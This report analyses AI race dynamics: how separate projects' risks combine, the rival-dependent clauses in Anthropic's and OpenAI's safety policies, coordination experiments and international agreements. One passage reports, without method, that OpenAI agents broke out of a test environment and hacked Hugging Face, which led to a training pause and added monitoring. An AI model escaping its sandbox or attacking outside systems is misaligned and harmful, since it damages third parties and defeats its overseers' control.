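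Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories accept that no company can slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but it could just as well be a stag hunt, since players in both games prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The games differ in whether a player would keep racing if its rivals stopped, and the petition doesn't show whether any of the companies would.

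Companies can also help make the premise true. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that opposes binding rules for everyone is in a poor position to argue that nothing can restrain its rivals.

### How dangerous the rivals are, and what one more adds

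Under the weakest-link rule, a developer can ignore its own risk only if some rival is at least as dangerous. Under the winner-only rule, a developer that stops passes its chance of winning to its rivals, so their risk matters too. Under the summation rule, how a developer compares with its rivals hardly matters, because even a fairly careful project adds its own risk to the total.

An AI system's danger depends on its capabilities as well as its safeguards. If the rivals are careless but a year behind, their systems may not yet be able to cause a catastrophe, in which case all the risk comes from the leader. The leading developer therefore can't argue that its restraint makes no difference until a rival catches up.

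The claim that one more project adds little risk is exactly true under a common threshold, as long as a rival is at least as dangerous. It is nearly true if failures are independent and the rivals are almost certain to cause a catastrophe anyway. Otherwise it can be badly wrong. *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, imagines a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The post argues that discovering a second, equally careless laboratory wouldn't excuse the first.

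The arithmetic supports this. Gan's two AI labs had the same monthly risk, and adding the second raised the danger over a year from about 11% to 21%. If accidents at the two biology laboratories are independent, an honest estimate of the risk each one adds would therefore show that neither is acceptable. An AI developer could conclude that it adds little risk only by assuming that its system and its rivals' would nearly always fail together, which the evidence on shared errors doesn't yet justify.

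### Whether rivals respond

The aggregation rule also determines how much the benefit of restraint depends on the rivals' response. In the earlier example, where two projects each had a 20% risk and failed independently, cutting one project's risk to 2% lowered the total by 14.4 percentage points even if the rival did not respond. A 10% chance that the rival makes the same cut adds about 1.8 points to the expected reduction. Under a common threshold, those 1.8 points are the entire expected benefit. A developer that believes in the weakest-link rule therefore needs to be very sure that it has no influence before it concludes that restraint is pointless. Influence can also do harm, as in a game of chicken, where a rival races because it sees that this developer has stopped.

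A small test came in 2026, when OpenAI slowed down alone at about the time the petition's signatories were arguing that no leading company could risk doing so. After its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

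It's weak evidence against the no-difference argument, though. OpenAI had an urgent reason of its own to fix its security, and two weeks is too short to show whether rivals would follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, argued in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". By November OpenAI was saying that its pause had hurt it competitively and warning that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

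### Three small additions to a large risk

A reader of *Marginal risk is BS* replied with an example in which one more developer adds little risk. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of aligning that AI well enough that it doesn't. The first to reach the dangerous level decides the outcome, because a well-aligned AI would hold off any unaligned ones. This is the winner-only rule, with a small chance that no developer reaches that level.

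The chance that at least one of the three gets there is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The first AI to do so has a 90% chance of being unaligned, so the total risk is 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.3%. With fewer developers, the same calculation gives:

| Developers | Somebody reaches the dangerous level | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
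| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

If one of the three developers withdraws, the risk falls only from 89.3% to 86.4%, so each can truthfully say that its own participation adds just 2.9 points. Those three contributions total 8.6 points, less than a tenth of the combined risk. The other 80.6 points appear in no developer's figure because any two developers would probably cause the same harm without the third. If two left together, the risk would fall by 17.3 points, three times the sum of their separate contributions. If all three left, it would fall to zero.

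The post's author had estimated that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be between a third and a tenth of the total. In the example, the marginal risk is about a thirtieth of the total. The author accepted the correction but replied that the original estimate works better when the risks are smaller. That is right if failures are independent. Three projects with a 2% risk each create a total risk of 5.9%, and removing one cuts that total by nearly a third.

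Under the winner-only rule, however, making the AIs safer doesn't change the share of the total risk that one developer's departure removes. If each developer in the example had a 98% chance of aligning its AI, the total risk would be about 2%, and one departure would still remove only a thirtieth of it. A developer is so easy to replace because the others are likely to reach the dangerous level. If each had only a 10% chance of reaching it, one departure would remove 30% of the total risk.

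The author also doubted that anyone would want to go first at such odds, which would make this a coordination problem, like a stag hunt. The payoffs in the earlier winner-only game support this. With a 90% chance of catastrophe, a developer whose rivals all held back would want to race only if it valued victory more than nine times as much as it feared the catastrophe. So the conditions that make each developer's contribution look small also give all of them a strong reason to stop together.

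Small contributions can also build up over time. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1 point in a month, the total rises by 10 points, though each company can call its own increase minor. If every company then treats the new total as the background risk when it makes its next decision, the process can repeat. A single company can also split one large increase into several small ones. The author mentions a limit on how fast a developer may add risk, but had not seen anyone propose one.

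### Safeguards that depend on rivals' conduct

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made parts of their safety policies depend on what rivals do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the change by saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer do safety research.

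Anthropic still promises some protections whatever its rivals do, including safeguards against the use of its models to make biological weapons. Its commitments to delay are conditional. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
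- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments of that kind, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay as needed to do so.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is better and would cost Anthropic no more, but it won't necessarily delay in order to do so.

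Anthropic is therefore released from its commitment to match the other competitors if even one lacks strong safeguards, or if there is too little evidence about one. Anthropic can still pause in such cases and promises to "strongly consider" it.

The commitment that applies when Anthropic leads makes sense under any aggregation rule, because a developer with no near rival creates all of the risk itself. The commitment that applies only if *all* competitors have strong safeguards fits the weakest-link rule. Suppose Anthropic and one competitor each have a 20% risk, and another competitor has a 2% risk. If Anthropic cuts its risk to 2%, the total stays at 20% under a common threshold, but falls from 37.3% to 23.2% if failures are independent. The second commitment would not bind Anthropic here because one competitor is reckless, even though keeping it would lower the total risk by 14 percentage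 points if failures are independent.

The policy requires Anthropic to explain more when it relies on the no-difference argument. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because its marginal contribution is small, its published Risk Report must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of continuing and list what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the Risk Reports, which cover both overall and marginal risk, as a way for Anthropic to signal concern about the whole industry. But the policy defines marginal risk analysis with reference to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and "unavoidably" presupposes that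 rivals will go ahead anyway.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticized Anthropic's move from an unconditional to a conditional policy, calling it "massive". The participant argued that if Anthropic had always meant its commitment to depend on other companies, it could have said so in the earlier policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has included a clause about rivals since April 2025, which *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* described as a response to growing competitive pressure. The clause applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another leading developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two levels of danger, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

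- doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

Under the weakest-link rule, the overall risk wouldn't rise as long as OpenAI stayed more protective than the other developer, so the condition about overall risk would be redundant. That condition matters if the risks add up. Suppose the rival has a 20% risk and OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until its own risk rises from 2% to 15%. OpenAI would still be safer than the rival, and under a common threshold the total would stay at 20%. If failures are independent, the total would rise from 21.6% to 32%, which should rule the change out. The clause doesn't specify how to estimate overall risk, so whether it permits the change depends on which rule OpenAI's staff assume.

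Requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the other developer prevents one kind of downward spiral. Two companies with the same clause couldn't take turns undercutting each other, because the less protective one could never use it. But every other company could still weaken its protections almost to that company's level, much as the projects in Polborn's model all moved up to the level of the boldest.

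Without good information about its rivals, OpenAI has to keep the safeguards its framework requires, whereas Anthropic, in the same position, has no commitment to delay. OpenAI's internal advisers also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" in ordinary release decisions, so rivals' conduct can matter even when the clause doesn't apply. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a new model, Astra, as the company's first with Critical capability in cybersecurity. The existing clause could justify weaker safeguards for Astra only if a rival had a comparably dangerous model with poorer safeguards.

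### Displacing a worse developer

One reader of *Marginal risk is BS* objected that people who work on AGI justify it by saying they think they improve the odds of a good future, not by claiming to add only a little risk. The author replied that the post was about the use of marginal risk in policy, not anyone's personal reasons.

A careful developer might lower the risk by winning a race that a less careful one would otherwise have won. If so, dropping out would raise the risk, which contradicts the claim that one developer makes no difference. Anthropic's policy uses both ideas when it warns that a pause would let the least careful developers set the pace and cause responsible ones to lose influence.

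Whether displacement works depends on how the risks of separate projects combine. Suppose two rivals each have a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful developer with a 15% risk joins them (these numbers are invented).

| Rule | Total risk without the careful developer | Total risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's failure counts, with equal chances of winning | 30% | 25% |
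| Any failure is enough, common threshold | 30% | 30% |
| Any failure is enough, independent failures | 51% | 58.4% |

Joining the race directly reduces risk only under the winner-only rule, and even then competition can cancel the benefit. If the newcomer makes its rivals hurry and each rival's risk rises above 37.5%, everyone would have been safer had the newcomer stayed out.

If failures are independent, the careful developer has to drive a rival out of the race to lower the total risk, for instance by taking its customers or researchers. Replacing one rival completely would lower the total from 51% to 40.5%. But the careful developer might instead become a third competitor, so its entry lowers the expected risk only if it has at least a 41% chance of driving a rival out. A developer may also hope to reduce the risk through its safety research or its influence on governments. Those benefits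 are harder to estimate, and the developer estimating them usually wants to stay in the race.

### When going slowly is the better choice

Katja Grace, in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argues that the race to build AI differs from an ordinary arms race, where one side can pull ahead and win. The winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. The best choice for a single developer might therefore be to go slowly, depending on:

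- how much safety slower progress buys;
- how far one party's safety work benefits the others;
- how badly off those who fall behind would be;
- how much danger each additional fast-moving party creates;
- how the other parties react.

The no-difference argument assumes that an additional racer creates almost no danger and that the others won't react. It also leaves out how one developer's safety work can help others. Suppose one of two projects slows down and publishes a safety method like the one in the earlier example, which cut a project's risk from 20% to 2%. Its rival keeps racing but adopts enough of the method to get half that reduction, which lowers its risk to 11%. If failures are independent, the total risk falls from 36% to 12.8%. Under a common threshold, it falls from 20% to 11%, but it would have stayed at 20% if the first project had slowed down without sharing the method.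 So even under the weakest-link rule, a developer that leaves the race can reduce the risk if it uses the time to make the worst project safer.

Slowing down still has to be worth what the developer gives up. Suppose the developer puts the loss from a catastrophe at 100 and the loss from falling behind a rival that doesn't slow down at 5. Suppose also that slowing down would cut its own risk from 20% to 2% while its rival's stayed at 20%. If failures are independent, it should slow down even if it is certain that its rival won't, because the total risk would fall by 14.4 points, which is worth 14.4 to the developer, more than the 5 it would lose. Under a common threshold, with no method to share, it should slow down only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above about 22%.

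## How rivals can reach joint restraint, and what agreement each rule requires

A developer that will slow down only if its rival is likely enough to follow has to guess whether it will. Economists have studied such guesses since the 1980s by paying volunteers to play small versions of these games. The players' behaviour depends heavily on how their contributions combine.

Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the summation, weakest-link and best-shot rules in two ways. When one player moved after seeing the other's choice, the results strongly confirmed their prediction that there would be least free riding under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. When both players submitted sealed bids, they made only partial progress towards the best outcome. The difference makes sense under the weakest-link rule, because a player who can see that the other has contributed a lot has no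 reason to fear being let down.

### Large groups and fixed pairs

The best-known weakest-link experiment is reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7, and each student's earnings depended on their own effort and the lowest effort in the group. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

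In the first round, about a third of the students chose an effort of 7 and hardly anyone chose 1. By the tenth round, most chose 1, and the lowest effort in every group was 1. But when two students played together repeatedly, 12 of the 14 pairs settled on 7.

The payoffs help explain the difference. Choosing 7 earns $0.60 more than choosing 1 if everyone else chooses 7, and $0.60 less if anyone chooses 1. If people choose only between those two numbers, 7 is the better bet when the chance that everyone else chooses it is above 50%. A single partner therefore has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7, while each of 14 others choosing independently has to be at least 95% likely to do so. With fixed partners, a student who keeps choosing 7 can also show the other that it is safe to do the same.

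### Leaving the work to somebody else

Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, compared summation, where both players' purchases add up, with best-shot, where only the larger purchase counts. Their 126 students played 14 rounds in pairs, with new partners each round, and bought units of a shared investment at 10 cents each. The three versions were summation with both players choosing at once, summation with one player choosing first, and best-shot with one player choosing first.

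When one player chose first, theory predicted that under both rules the first player would buy nothing and earn $1.14, while the second would buy eight units and earn $0.35. In the last five rounds, 61% of best-shot games ended this way, compared with 17% of summation games. When both players chose at once under summation, theory predicted that the player who valued the investment more would buy everything, but this happened only 1% of the time.

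The players seem to have cared about fairness, but the best-shot rule gave them little chance to act on it. If two people buy four units each, they have eight under summation but only four under best-shot, where the money spent on the other four is wasted. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people depart from the selfish prediction when it gives unequal earnings and another outcome would be both fairer and better for the lower earner.

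This suggests that in a best-shot race, the side that commits itself first may well succeed in leaving safety to the other. It may also encourage both sides to commit quickly.

### When nobody knows how much safety is enough

AI developers don't know how much care would prevent a catastrophe. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) tested how such uncertainty affects cooperation, using 580 students in Vienna. Each member of a group of ten had 20 tokens and lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to reach the threshold, while under summation the group's total had to reach ten times that threshold.

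Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per person, while others knew only that it was between 10 and 20. Every group played once without communicating. The students then joined new groups, announced nonbinding pledges of how much they would give, and played again. The table shows the average chance of reaching the threshold.

| Rule | Pledges | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
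| Weakest-link | No | 30% | 2% |
| Weakest-link | Yes | 90% | 15% |
| Summation | No | 30% | 37% |
| Summation | Yes | 60% | 50% |

When participants knew the threshold and made pledges, the weakest-link groups did better than the summation groups. Their members knew to give 15 tokens, and 99% gave at least that much. Uncertainty about the threshold removed this advantage, and even a range of only 14 to 16 tokens cut the success rate to 46%.

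Average contributions hardly changed when the threshold became uncertain, and the damage came from a few people. In the weakest-link groups with pledges and an uncertain threshold, 5% of students gave nothing. If such people are scattered at random, about 40% of groups of ten will contain at least one, while a pair will have about a 10% chance of containing one. In the experiment, 40% of the groups had a member whose contribution was too low for any possible threshold.

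Standard theory gave more reason to expect uncertainty to do harm under summation. When the threshold is very uncertain, one person's contribution makes little difference to whether the total reaches it, so giving nothing is the only symmetric equilibrium. In earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, success did fall from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues can't fully explain why their own students did better, but they suggest it was because the students mostly kept their pledges. The evidence that uncertainty is harmful under the weakest-link rule is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is harmless under summation.

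AI developers could get some of the benefit of a known threshold by agreeing on a specific standard for everyone to meet. Each developer would then know what the others expected, but not whether the standard was high enough, so the agreement might restore only part of the trust that the students had when they knew that 15 tokens would protect them.

### An AI race for small prizes

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people online to play rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the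 race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

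The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's most recent choice. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were roughly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it, though this correlation may not be entirely causal.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often after a round in which both had been safe, but this result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first choices. After rounds in which a player had been unsafe, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so somebody should test it again before a government relies on it.

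The payoffs show why mutual safety was hard to maintain. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds, the average length, and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who are always safe expect 59 units each, and two who are always unsafe expect about 7. If each player had to choose one of these strategies for the whole game, this would be a stag hunt. But a player who takes a single unsafe step against a rival who is always safe wins the race with only a 10% risk of a setback, and expects about 99 units. When a small lead decides the race, the parties to an agreement have to be able to detect small violations as well as large ones.

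In this experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the results don't show whether people would be more or less careful if their recklessness could also ruin their rivals.

### From students to states

These experiments can't show how likely the United States or China would be to keep an agreement, because a government's situation differs from that of a student with 20 tokens. A government has far more at stake and years to think, and it can send inspectors or impose sanctions. It also contains people who disagree, so a promise by one leader may not survive the next election.

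The comparisons between treatments are more useful than the percentages. Two governments that deal with each other for decades are more like the fixed pairs than the groups of 15, which is a reason for some optimism about a race with two serious contenders. A field of ten companies in several countries is more like the large groups. The few students who gave nothing may have been confused, and a state is less likely to be reckless out of confusion. But it might be reckless because it believes the danger is small, which would do just as much harm under the weakest-link rule.

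### Who has to sign

The rules also differ in how many projects an agreement must cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five projects each carry a 20% risk and that joining an agreement cuts a project's risk to 2%. In the winner-only column, every project is equally likely to win.

| Projects covered | Weakest-link (common threshold) | Any failure is enough, independent failures | Only the winner's safety counts | Best-shot (common threshold) |
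|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 67.2% | 20% | 20% |
| One | 20% | 59.9% | 16.4% | 2% |
| Four | 20% | 26.2% | 5.6% | 2% |
| All five | 2% | 9.6% | 2% | 2% |

Under the weakest-link rule, the first four signatures don't reduce the risk until the fifth rival signs too. If failures are independent, the first four reduce it by 41 percentage points, and the fifth by almost 17 more. Under the best-shot rule, one signature is enough, so the rivals negotiate over which of them should sign.

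The winner-only risk figures are too low if the project that stays outside the agreement gains speed. If its chance of winning rose from one in five to one in two, the total risk with four projects covered would rise from 5.6% to 11%.

### An agreement for the weakest link

If the least safe project determines everyone's risk, a project that signs early accepts delay and gets no protection in return. In the earlier payoff matrices, a country that restrained itself alone got the worst outcome. An agreement can prevent this by taking effect only when every capable project has joined, so that no project has to slow down before the others do.

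However, one holdout can block the whole agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and some of them never have. If the risks add up instead, such a clause would be a mistake because it would delay cuts already worth making.

Each participant must also be able to see what the others are doing. In the weakest-link game with a competitive gain of 7 and a shared loss of 10, a country should hold back only if it is more than 70% sure that its rival will. If the same threshold applied to a country with four rivals, each 90% likely to comply, it should race, because the chance that all four comply is only 66%. For the country to hold back, inspections would have to raise its confidence in each rival to about 91.5%.

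Inspectors should probably report whether projects keep the agreed rules, and be more careful about revealing how capable each project is. Emery and colleagues found that revealing capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

### Smallpox: paying for the last outbreak

The eradication of smallpox shows that rivals can solve a weakest-link problem. No country could safely stop vaccinating its people and checking travellers until every country had got rid of the disease. The United States had no smallpox after 1949 but went on vaccinating for more than 20 years.

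The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958, and the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped it up in 1967. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), the WHO's history by Frank Fenner, Donald Henderson and colleagues, puts the cost from 1967 at about $300 million. Countries where the disease was still spreading paid about two thirds, and outside donors paid roughly $98 million. The Soviet Union also gave more than a billion doses of vaccine.

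Paying was in the donors' own interest. Smallpox precautions cost the United States about $150 million a year in the late 1960s, more than all the outside money spent on the campaign, so it would have gained even if it had provided all of that money alone. The countries with smallpox gained too, because their people stopped dying of it.

The same bargain is harder for AI. Smallpox causes an obvious rash, has no animal hosts and leaves survivors immune, so health workers could find outbreaks and confirm that a country was clear. A dangerous training run has no such obvious sign. Helping Somalia eliminate smallpox didn't help it overtake other countries, whereas money or technical help for a careless AI project might make that project a stronger competitor.

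After 1977 the problem became one of adding up risks, because each laboratory that still held the smallpox virus was a separate place from which it could escape. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. The WHO then persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, until only one in the United States and one in Russia officially kept any. Each laboratory that gave up its samples reduced the total risk, whether or not the others did the same.

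### When should the careful pay the careless?

Alejandro Caparrós and Michael Finus study such bargains in general in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-Link Technology* (2020). They find that identical countries need no formal agreement, because they all want the same level of provision. If countries differ, an agreement could make them better off as a group, but it fails unless some countries pay others. With such payments, these differences can make an agreement easier to sustain.

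The example of Anna and Ben at the start of the report shows how this can happen. Anna valued a working system so much more than Ben did that she could pay him to make a greater effort and still be better off. If they had valued it equally, they would have had nothing to trade.

A new problem appears when more than one person is in Anna's position. Suppose two people would each gain 2.2 from Ben's extra effort, and he needs only 0.4 to compensate him for it. Either could pay him alone, so each may wait for the other to do it. Safety still follows the weakest-link rule, but paying Ben is closer to a best-shot problem. Smallpox donors faced this problem too, and the campaign was often short of money even though it was an excellent bargain.

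Paying a careless AI project gives others a reason to look careless. It would be safer to provide things that are useful only for safety, such as security equipment or help with testing. Under a common threshold, support should stop once the project is as safe as the next worst project, unless that one gets help too.

### A limit on the total

If failures are independent, rivals need to limit the total risk, so the limit for each project must depend on how many projects there are. To keep the total at 5%, five equally risky projects could each have a risk of about 1%, but ten could have only about 0.5% each. If the standard for each project stayed the same regardless of their number, the total risk would grow with each new entrant.

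One solution is to divide a fixed allowance of risk among the projects and let them trade it, as some governments do with pollution permits. A project that could become safer cheaply would sell part of its allowance, and a newcomer would have to buy some. But nobody can yet measure a project's risk to within half a percentage point, so inspectors would have to measure something easier, such as computing power or the number of projects training the most capable systems, and hope that it tracked the risk.

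An agreement that covers only some projects is still useful here, but it invites free riding. An outsider is safer because of the members' restraint, and it may race harder because they have slowed down. In the example with five projects, the outsider's risk would have to rise from 20% to more than 64% before the agreement among the other four made the world less safe. So the members don't have to wait for everyone to join, although the outsider's choice still greatly affects the total risk.

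### Choosing a leader and compensating the rest

Under the best-shot rule, an agreement has to settle which project will provide the protection and what the others will get. Inspectors should concentrate on the protector, because everyone depends on its safety. The others need some assurance that it will protect them and won't use its position to dominate them. In the earlier best-shot race with a competitive gain of 7, the country that held back lost 7 and its rival gained 7. A payment of 7 from the rival would leave them even, but, as with promises to share a prize, the winner may no longer need to keep its word.

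Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose offering rivals knowledge, instead of money, in return for restraint. They take the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear power, some of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Only nine of the about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so, although other causes, such as protection by a nuclear-armed ally, also contributed to this restraint.

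In the model, two states do research on AI. Each discovery brings benefits and may produce *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research by either state can also cause accidents that harm both. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

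The leader is certain to win, and the laggard keeps getting tested technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Regular cash payments wouldn't work as well. As the leader pulled further ahead, the laggard would lose its ability to rejoin the race, and the leader would have no more reason to pay. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to rejoin the race remains credible.

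According to *The IAEA Solution*, when the prize is large, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is two discoveries behind, both sides accept the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses, because it expects to win anyway. A very large gap can also prevent a race if everyday AI brings only small benefits, since a laggard with little hope of winning then has no other reason to do research. If those benefits are large enough, no gap prevents a race.

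Accident risks add up in this model, so the pact makes the world safer by removing one of two sources. Under a common threshold, the laggard's restraint alone would remove no danger, because the leader would continue. It could help only if the leader used the time to be more careful, which is plausible but isn't part of the model. Stafford and Trager also leave out the danger that transformative AI might itself go wrong. If they included it, everyone's safety under the pact would depend on the leader, and the laggard would want to inspect the safety of the leader's project before agreeing.

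It is also hard to decide which knowledge is safe to share. Some critics of the nuclear bargain think civilian help has spread the means to build weapons. Peaceful and hostile uses are probably harder to separate in AI, where the same methods can improve a tutoring program and a cyberattack. The model assumes that shared knowledge causes no new accidents, which may be true of a tested product but not of a general technique that the laggard can develop further.

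### The Paris Call and the talks in Shenzhen

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

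The Call fails the coverage test under the weakest-link rule because it leaves out Google, one of the strongest developers, and the Chinese companies that release the most capable downloadable models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but they had the two highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, so their signatures don't cover the projects rated least careful.

If risks add up, the missing signatures matter less, since any signatory that became safer because of the Call would lower the total risk. The wording matters more, because it lets each signatory decide when outside testing is appropriate, so a company could comply without changing anything.

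The shared alerts may be the most useful part. In the summer's break-ins, several companies had trouble with tests run by the same outside firm. A prompt warning from one could have led the others to check their own tests. Alerts help most when projects share a flaw, which is also when the weakest-link rule is most likely to apply. They would do more good if the signatories also sent them to Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories.

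By contrast, the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen that month involved governments with authority over nearly all the leading projects, including those of Google and Meta. An agreement between them could come close to the coverage that the weakest-link rule requires. But Trump gave no details of the "joint guardrails" that he said both sides thought necessary, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

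The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific rule, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this rule. It could be worth keeping even if the other side broke it, because each country's automated weapons are a separate source of accidental war. But it would be very hard to check, since an outsider can't easily tell whether a person or a program made a decision.

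Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that an earlier summit, in September, had produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments can use these to exchange promises, and the Vienna experiment suggests that even unenforceable promises may help. But the students in that experiment promised a specific number of tokens, which everyone in their group could see, while Washington and Beijing have not yet named a number.
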